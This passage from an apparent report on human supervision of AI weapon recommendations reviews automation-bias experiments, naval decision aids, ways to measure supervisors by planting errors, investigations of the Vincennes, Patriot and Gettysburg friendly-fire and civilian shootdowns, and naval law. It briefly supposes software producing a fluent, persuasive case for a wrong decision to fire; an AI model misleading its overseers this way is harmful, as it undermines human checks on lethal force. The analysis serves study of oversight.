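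In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, but those percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

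The reported rates at which people rejected correct advice, 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the public, are probably much too high and so overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what we would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included, and about twice what we would expect if only rounds where the advice contradicted the first answer were included. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who were right the first time, received advice that agreed, and kept their answer.

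Military training and education about AI may have helped the cadets resist bad advice, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show why the cadets resisted it better.

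A third experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found far more deference. In it, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its assessment, participants answered again, and they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's assessments were random, but nobody had told the participants.

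When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Laboratory participants were right 72% of the time before hearing from the robot, but only 54% after it disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, worse than guessing. People reversed their judgement almost as often when the machine had no humanlike face or gestures and only displayed text.

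The participants had no feedback showing that the robot was unreliable, and the online group rated it as better at the task than themselves. Participants deferred to the robot mostly when they felt unsure, which was reasonable given what they knew. The result is weaker evidence about trained officers than about anyone using an aid of unknown quality, such as a crew with new software and no published error rate.

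The gap between the cadets and the drone players probably depends largely on whether they could check the advice. The cadets had a picture and a guide, while the drone players had only a memory of a symbol. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, suggests the same. In 2024, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without AI that labelled objects on the screen. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect. On our frigate, a supervisor who can point a camera at the suspected minelayer is therefore better placed to catch a mistake than one who sees only a track and a label.

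People may also distrust a machine's ethics more than its calculations. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received a robot's advice on ethical military decisions often said a computer can't understand morality, even when they agreed with its suggestion. None reported following the advice blindly. But people don't always know what influenced them. The West Point cadets doubted that AI is more accurate than humans, yet they changed their answers about as often in response to an AI (6.5%) as to a human analyst (6.1%).

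### Naval teams in coastal waters

The US Navy began studying its officers under stress after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports on a study of ten teams in a simulated Aegis operations room. In the scenarios, set in the Persian Gulf, aircraft of uncertain origin approached and ignored warnings. As in many real encounters, the aircraft then flew away, so the teams never learned what the pilots had intended.

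Observers recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall picture, which happened 33 times. In 21 cases, the team didn't act on something a member had communicated. Only four errors involved warning an aircraft too early or at the wrong level, and nearly all the rest were things the teams did late or failed to do. This suggests that crews would struggle to catch omissions, because they have to notice for themselves whatever the software hasn't flagged.

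The Navy then built a display to help. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested it with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the display added. The display showed how a contact had moved and which planned responses were due, but it did not choose a weapon. It also listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment and the assumptions behind it.

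With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took more of the required defensive actions in time. They didn't issue more warnings, so they apparently hadn't just become more aggressive. Officers said the list of evidence was valuable when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. But the researchers couldn't separate the list's effect from the effect of the rest of the display, and they didn't plant wrong assessments to see who would notice.

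Earlier tests also found that teams kept their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later. Removing the machine's recommendation would therefore leave the crew with a similar bias towards its own first judgement.

More recent research on ships has not yet tested people working with an AI. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, mostly students, to classify vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs. They were right about 81% of the time, but in the main scenarios they missed between 25% and 40% of the suspect vessels, usually by calling them uncertain. People who tend to choose "uncertain" might also reject a correct software alarm as too drastic. The researchers plan to add an AI that learns from experts' decisions and estimates when it is likely to be wrong.

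No public experiment seems to have tested serving naval officers with weapon recommendations from a current AI model, some of them deliberately wrong. The West Point cadets are future officers, but the "AI" in their experiment was a script. The Air Force's DASH experiments used serving battle managers, but the published results don't show how often the managers accepted a bad plan.

Older experiments can still show how people behave, but current models are right far more often than a robot that gives random advice, and they can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

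### What makes people check?

An explanation helps if it gives the supervisor something to verify. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the minelayer, "dropped three objects in the last ten minutes" is a better explanation than "matches known minelayers" because the supervisor can check it against the camera recording.

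Statements about reliability also change behaviour, though not always for the better. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The experiment made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. The researchers saw the difference as well-judged trust, but the label only made the cadets more willing to follow the advice. The public hardly reacted to the label. If a confidence figure on a warship's screen is based on poor testing, it could mislead careful officers the most.

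The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites 1998 research in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Both results could be right, because the West Point experiment measured only errors of commission. Officers may learn from training to question the advice they see, but after years with a reliable system they may stop checking for what it missed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that a badly designed interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

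The drone players and the cadets both had to answer before they saw the machine's advice. The drone players still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed, while the cadets reversed far fewer. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much answering first helped as a safeguard.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring users to think for a while before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the participants were planning healthy meals. On our frigate, the operator would have time for this with the minelayer but not with a missile, and during a rush the delay would lengthen the queue of recommendations.

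### Why accuracy can't measure supervision

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The supervisor rejects 30 of the wrong ones, but also 38 good ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The software alone is right 95% of the time. With a supervisor, the correct decisions are the 912 good recommendations approved and the 30 wrong ones rejected, so accuracy falls to 94.2%. The ship would do better without the supervisor if only accuracy mattered, but the supervisor also cuts the number of wrong recommendations approved from 50 to 20, a reduction of 60%.

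Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, though they are seldom equally bad. The supervisor prevents 30 wrong approvals but causes 38 wrong rejections, so supervision is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than 38 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That is easily true if a wrong approval means sinking a fishing boat and a wrong rejection means watching a suspect for another five minutes. Against incoming missiles, rejecting a good recommendation could lead to the loss of the ship, and the same supervisor might do more harm than good.

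If a second, equally skilled reviewer checked the 932 approvals, they would reject 12 of the remaining 20 wrong recommendations, leaving 8. But they would also reject about 36 more good ones, and accuracy would fall to 91.8%.

This calculation assumes that the second reviewer catches the remaining errors as easily as the first reviewer caught the others. The remaining errors may be subtler, and two people reading the same wrong label will often make the same mistake. The second reviewer may also defer to the first, just as the cadets took advice from a human analyst about as readily as from an AI. A second reviewer should therefore work from different evidence and decide before learning the first reviewer's verdict. An objection also helps only if the crew acts on it, and the 21 ignored communications in the naval study suggest that it might not.

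The override rate can mislead too. In our example, the supervisor rejects 6.8% of recommendations. Compare two other ships, each with 1,000 recommendations:

| | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 5 | 8 |
| Good ones rejected | 5 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong ones approved | 45 | 2 |

A ship with mediocre software and an inattentive supervisor can have the same low override rate as a ship with good software and an alert supervisor. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean bad software or a supervisor who distrusts good software. To tell these cases apart, a navy needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and it may never find that out for recommendations made at sea.

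### Planting errors in exercises

In an exercise, the navy can measure how often supervisors catch bad recommendations. Instructors mix deliberately wrong ones into a simulated watch and count how many the supervisor rejects. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether the screener reacts.

The instructors also have to count the good recommendations that the supervisor rejects, because a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The four outcomes are the same as in the West Point experiment, but the scoring should separate advice that changes the supervisor's mind from advice the supervisor already agreed with.

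Planted errors should resemble those the software makes, such as a plan that ignores cloud cover or a harm estimate that leaves out a ferry. To test for omissions, instructors can remove the alert for a real threat and leave its track on the screen. They can also compare the share of errors a supervisor catches in the first and last hours of a watch. If it falls from 60% to 30%, a shorter watch would help more than a better explanation from the software.

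Planted errors should also be rare. In the experiments with aircraft and drones, about half of the advice was wrong or contradicted the participant, and a crew that expects this will be unusually suspicious. At a more realistic error rate of 2%, instructors need 1,000 recommendations to plant 20 errors, which takes almost 17 hours of watches at one recommendation a minute. If the supervisor catches 12 of the 20, the true catch rate could still plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow that to about 50% to 70%.

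Instructors should reveal every planted error soon afterwards, because an unexplained error could teach the crew to make the same mistake. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors when they no longer had its help.

Reviewers can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors a supervisor missed on real patrols. Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of planted errors, and a later review of the override records finds that 30 of the supervisor's rejections at sea were justified. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the software made about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 errors, and the supervisor missed about 20 of them. If the real errors were harder to spot, the supervisor missed more.

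## What went wrong when supervised systems fired on friends and civilians?

Investigations of real failures can trace how an error reached the supervisors. Official investigators have examined three sets of failures in detail, all involving weapons under human supervision. An American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and another American cruiser shot down a jet from its own strike group in 2024.

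### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the plane and killed 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

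| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0647 | The ship's radar picks up the airliner 47 nautical miles away |
| 0649–0650 | The crew sends its first radio warnings, and an operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | Captain Will Rogers tells the task force commander that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The commander agrees but tells him to warn it first |
| 0652 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles and Rogers holds fire |
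| 0653 | A sailor begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 0654:05 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 0654:43 | The first missile hits, 8 miles from the ship |

Aegis recorded an airliner climbing steadily inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 diving to attack.

The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a transponder code. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner's track, the device for reading transponder replies was set to the area around Bandar Abbas. It didn't follow the track automatically, and nobody changed the setting for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the device had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s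 and announced a fighter, although Aegis never attached that code to the airliner.

The timing made the mistake more believable. The operations room had the airline schedule, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. A less censored copy of the US Department of Defense report lists F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas beginning at 0700 GMT on each of the two previous days, 13 minutes later in the day than the airliner's take-off. Standing orders also required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was labelled as suspect before anyone had examined it. The general in charge of Central Command later ordered that instruction corrected.

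The altitude error is harder to explain, because the correct figure was on the crew's own consoles.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Descending |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet |

One operator said of the last figure, 7,800 feet, that he hadn't "been able to get [it] out of my mind". The airliner did pass through that altitude, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The investigators concluded that at least one sailor had remembered the reading as having come earlier.

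That can't explain the reports that Rogers heard before he fired. The sailor who made them may have read out the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on the display. Three other people supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from the same voice circuit, in which case their agreement added little evidence. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect.

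The large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude in real time. It appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, which didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers was also busy with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment to the floor.

The rules of engagement required positive identification before the ship could declare an aircraft hostile and fire at it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Rogers relied on this exception because the aircraft was heading for the ship, not responding to warnings and apparently diving. But an airliner could easily have failed to respond to the warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to monitor the international distress frequency, and the warnings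 didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. The ship also illuminated the aircraft with its fire-control radar, which a fighter pilot would notice but an airliner normally has no equipment to detect.

Several people could have stopped the shot. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the altitude readout in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. Rogers had earlier rearranged the watch, so the officer who would normally have checked such reports was working largely as a console operator. Another officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, the captain judged the aircraft harmless and turned to another contact. The task force commander could not check what the Vincennes told him because he had no working data link.

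The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the matter, given everything else Rogers believed. The timing fits Crist's view, since Rogers held fire at 20 miles and decided to shoot within 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. But the aircraft was approaching the range at which Rogers thought waiting was too dangerous, which could also explain the timing.

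Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no discipline. He also found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. After the engagement, Crowe's first public account still wrongly described the aircraft as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed the errors by comparing his account with Fogarty's findings.

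### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but Patriot had no general role against aircraft.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the jet's transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard.

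The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. The British board of inquiry thought those rules too weak to prevent such a mistake, because they allowed the crew to fire at anything the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

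A missing transponder reply was one of the criteria. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and that some such faults gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but only if they knew about the fault. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler type of transponder query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

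A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on recognising false alarms. Headquarters might have recognised the jet if the battery had been properly connected. The planners who wrote the return procedures could have kept aircraft out of the path of Patriot missiles.

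On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White. He was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the battery was in automatic mode, so when an officer ordered its launchers made ready, it fired without an order to fire.

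After the shootdowns, a senior Army general who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" requested a study, and John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory took part in it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced that trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures never covered it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made people even more confident in the system.

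As Patriot became more automated, its operators became supervisors, but the Army kept training them through routine drills and often gave key positions to inexperienced people. An Army board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had taught them.

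The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

With a ratio like that, a very low error rate can still be dangerous. Suppose 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer a transponder query, and 1% of those silent aircraft briefly fly like a missile. These percentages are invented. For each real missile, the number of friendly aircraft that look like one is

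4,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.4

About 29% of the "missiles" on the screen (0.4 ÷ 1.4) would then be friendly aircraft, even though the software would misidentify only one friendly flight in 10,000. That low error rate would give an operator good reason to trust the software overall, but by itself it would be little reason to trust the next missile alarm.

Two of the American units' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, so the actual share was 18%. With so few engagements, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the transponder system and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. It was puzzled that poor transponder performance in many earlier exercises had never led to a proper repair.

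### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times describe its findings.

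| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Jets leave the carrier to strike targets in Yemen |
| 6–9 p.m. | Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassign some jets to air defence |
| 11:25–11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning jets |
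| Within about five minutes | Reports of friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling others, but the jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. People in the operations room thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". An incoming cruise missile would have been a hostile act, so the ship could have fired on one in self-defence.

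Much of the equipment that should have corrected the label was failing. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which reads military transponders, had failed repeatedly and sometimes showed out-of-date information. The people on watch didn't know it wasn't working, so they had no reason to treat a missing friendly signal as a fault. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the strike group's radar plane was having radar trouble.

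The cruiser's crew had little recent practice with the aircraft they were protecting. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's strikes. Its captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised when commanders reassigned the strike jets to air defence, and called his superiors to say so.

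The carrier's staff knew that jets were coming back to land and could have made sure the Gettysburg's crew knew. Better-informed operators on the cruiser could have challenged the "unknown" labels. After the first missile launched, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile, and somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. The second launch came so soon that an order to stop firing might not have prevented it, but for almost five minutes afterwards only the crew's own restraint protected the third jet.

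The investigators judged Hodges more severely than Fogarty had judged Rogers. They concluded that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to the captain. They also wrote that he had lost track of the situation, that his team couldn't help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shot. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

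The two verdicts differ partly because the investigators used different tests. Fogarty gave most weight to what people had told Rogers, while the Gettysburg investigators also asked what Hodges could have known and fixed beforehand. Rogers might have done worse under the Gettysburg test, because the correct altitude was on a readout in his operations room and he had approved the watch arrangement that weakened the check on it.

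U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. This short summary leaves out the faulty equipment, so someone who read nothing else could think that better training would have been enough to prevent the shootdown. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

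### Cases without a full public investigation

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone, and both missed. Germany's defence ministry said the crew had first asked allied forces about the drone and none had claimed it. Asking was the right precaution, but it works only if somebody can identify every friendly aircraft in the area, and there seems to be no public investigation report to explain why nobody identified this one.

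There have been at least two more cases in the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian drone attack, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had misidentified all three. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Neither case appears to have a published investigation yet, and in both the shooter was apparently another aircraft, so we can learn little from them about warship crews.

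### Machine, human and organisational errors

The investigated shootdowns combined different kinds of error:

| | Equipment and software | People on watch | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The transponder reader didn't follow the selected track, and the large screens left out altitude | They misreported a climb as a descent, and nobody checked | Orders labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, and the new watch arrangement removed a check |
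| Tornado | The criteria for a missile were too broad, and the jet's transponder had failed | They accepted the classification and fired within about a minute | Training taught trust in the software, and the battery lacked codes and communications |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The software took a jet for a ballistic missile | By Scharre's account, an officer readied launchers that were in automatic mode | The Army knew of misclassifications but didn't prepare crews for them |
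| Gettysburg | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable | They mistook a friendly jet for a cruise missile | The ship had rarely worked with the strike group, and reports of the faults didn't reach those who needed them |

Sorting the causes this way involves some judgement. A screen that doesn't show altitude is an equipment fault, but somebody designed and approved it. A sailor who doesn't know the IFF has failed makes a human error only because of an organisational one. The columns are still useful because each identifies a different person who can fix the problem.

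The computer on the Vincennes had the correct altitude for Flight 655, but the captain acted on what people told him instead. In Kuwait, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a computer that was wrong. Training crews to be more suspicious of software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655 and could have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to check the readout. Laboratory studies of automation bias describe the Patriot crew's mistake much better than the Vincennes crew's.

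A rule requiring crews to compare two independent sources before firing would have helped both the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The Vincennes crew needed only to look at a number already on the console, which takes a second or two. The Patriot crew would have needed a working link to headquarters or a little more time. On the Gettysburg, the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air could have exposed the mistake if it had reached the cruiser by a route that didn't depend on the faulty systems. Checks like these are quick during an attack only if somebody has set them up beforehand.

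Transponders caused trouble in every investigated case except perhaps the second Patriot shootdown. The Vincennes crew attributed another aircraft's code to the airliner, the Tornado gave no reply, and the Gettysburg couldn't read its own side's signals reliably. Our frigate's rule of not counting a silent transponder as a sign of a military aircraft is therefore sensible. The rule should also keep a crew from treating "no friendly signal" as evidence until somebody has confirmed that the receiver works.

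Time pressure was real but varied from case to case. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, although Crist put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. The Patriot crew had about a minute in all. Rogers was fighting boats for most of the time he had, so one person assigned only to check the air picture might have helped him more than extra minutes.

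### What the cases can't show about AI

These were older automated systems, and nothing in the published findings suggests that a learned model ranked the weapons in any of them. Crowe stressed that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which was still left to human judgement. Patriot is the closest parallel to a modern recommender because it classified what it tracked, but it used criteria that people had written. The Gettysburg's Aegis was far newer than the one on the Vincennes, yet the faults investigators described were in identification and communication.

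Researchers therefore can't use these cases to estimate an AI recommender's error rate or how readily a crew would accept its advice. Nor can they tell whether such software would have made these shootdowns more or less likely. A program that compared the voice reports on the Vincennes with the recorded track could have warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing, but a different program, given the F-14 label and the intelligence warnings about an attack that weekend, might have written a persuasive case for firing. Researchers could test current models and crews on recorded data from such incidents, changing details to disguise the famous cases.

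### The engagements nobody investigates

Supporters of supervised weapons can object that shootdowns of friends and civilians get far more scrutiny than successful defences. The Patriot units that killed three airmen in 2003 also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. Failing to fire can also kill people. An Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, which had not defended itself, and the Vincennes crew had that attack in mind. In 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

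The objection is right that a list of failures can't show how often supervision fails. In the month before the Vincennes incident, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. On 2 July the USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening.

However, the record also looks better than it is because some mistakes escape scrutiny. In June 1988 the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing in Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. Air traffic control protested, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology. An incident like this, or a missile that happens to miss, reveals much the same weakness as a shootdown but draws far less attention.

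Investigators who study only failures can also mistake normal practice for a cause. Crowe argued that a crew in battle can't double-check every piece of information. If so, advisers may pass on unchecked altitude reports in successful engagements too. A navy could find out by choosing 20 successful engagements at random and examining the tapes as closely as Fogarty's team examined those from the Vincennes. If the adviser hadn't checked the altitude readout in 15 of them, blaming one officer for the same omission would make little sense, and the navy would have a strong reason to put altitude on the large screen.

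## What do law and policy require of the human role?

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each shot from a warship. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and those duties are the same whether they use a paper chart or a ranked list on a screen. Government policies address machines more directly, but some don't cover software that only makes recommendations.

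### Attacks among neutral ships

The duty of distinction allows our frigate to attack only military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The attack must also be proportionate, in the armed-conflict sense described earlier. The duty of precautions covers checking the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

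Naval lawyers usually consult two manuals on how these duties apply at sea. Experts convened by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law wrote the San Remo Manual of 1994, and the US Naval War College published the Newport Manual in 2023. Neither is a treaty. The San Remo Manual includes a few proposals for developing the law, while the Newport Manual aims to record only existing law.

Under the San Remo Manual, a neutral merchant ship loses its protection from attack only through its own conduct. A warship may stop and search a neutral ship that it reasonably suspects of carrying contraband or running a blockade. It may attack on that suspicion only if the ship has been warned and still clearly and deliberately refuses to stop, or resists. A neutral ship also becomes a lawful target if it fights for the enemy, passes it intelligence or sails in a convoy protected by enemy warships.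 If our frigate's country is at war, the enemy may therefore be entitled to treat the neutral ships the frigate is escorting as targets.

Software can't determine a ship's legal status from its flag alone. The status also depends on whether the ship has deliberately refused an order to stop, and a person has to judge whether it did or its radio was broken.

Small coastal fishing boats have special protection as long as they only fish and obey orders to stop or move away. A boat that lays mines loses this protection. Under the San Remo Manual, a crew that doubts whether a protected vessel or aircraft is helping the enemy must presume that it isn't. A default label such as "unknown assumed enemy", which the Vincennes gave to every track from Iran, is therefore a poor legal basis for an attack.

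### Does a less harmful weapon raise the standard?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the treaty duty of precautions. Its main paragraphs call for "feasible" precautions, and a separate paragraph on operations at sea and in the air calls for "reasonable" ones. Many lawyers read "reasonable" as slightly less demanding, though the San Remo Manual uses "feasible" at sea too. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts a similar duty as customary law, as the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) explains.

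Neither word requires a navy to buy loitering munitions, but if the frigate already carries one, the supervisor has to consider it. In the minelayer example, the missile was more likely than the loitering munition to succeed but also more likely to harm a bystander ship. The law sets no formula for weighing the chance of success against that risk. A commander could reasonably choose the missile because a boat that escapes may go on laying mines in front of tankers. If the munition were just as likely to succeed, the commander would need another reason to choose the missile, such as a jammed radio link or a lack of time.

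Davit Khachatryan argues in the Lieber Institute article that better information makes the duty stricter. He discusses uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside American fighters, draw enemy fire and extend the pilot's view. A pilot with more time and clearer facts has fewer excuses, so a mistake that was once defensible may come to count as a lack of care.

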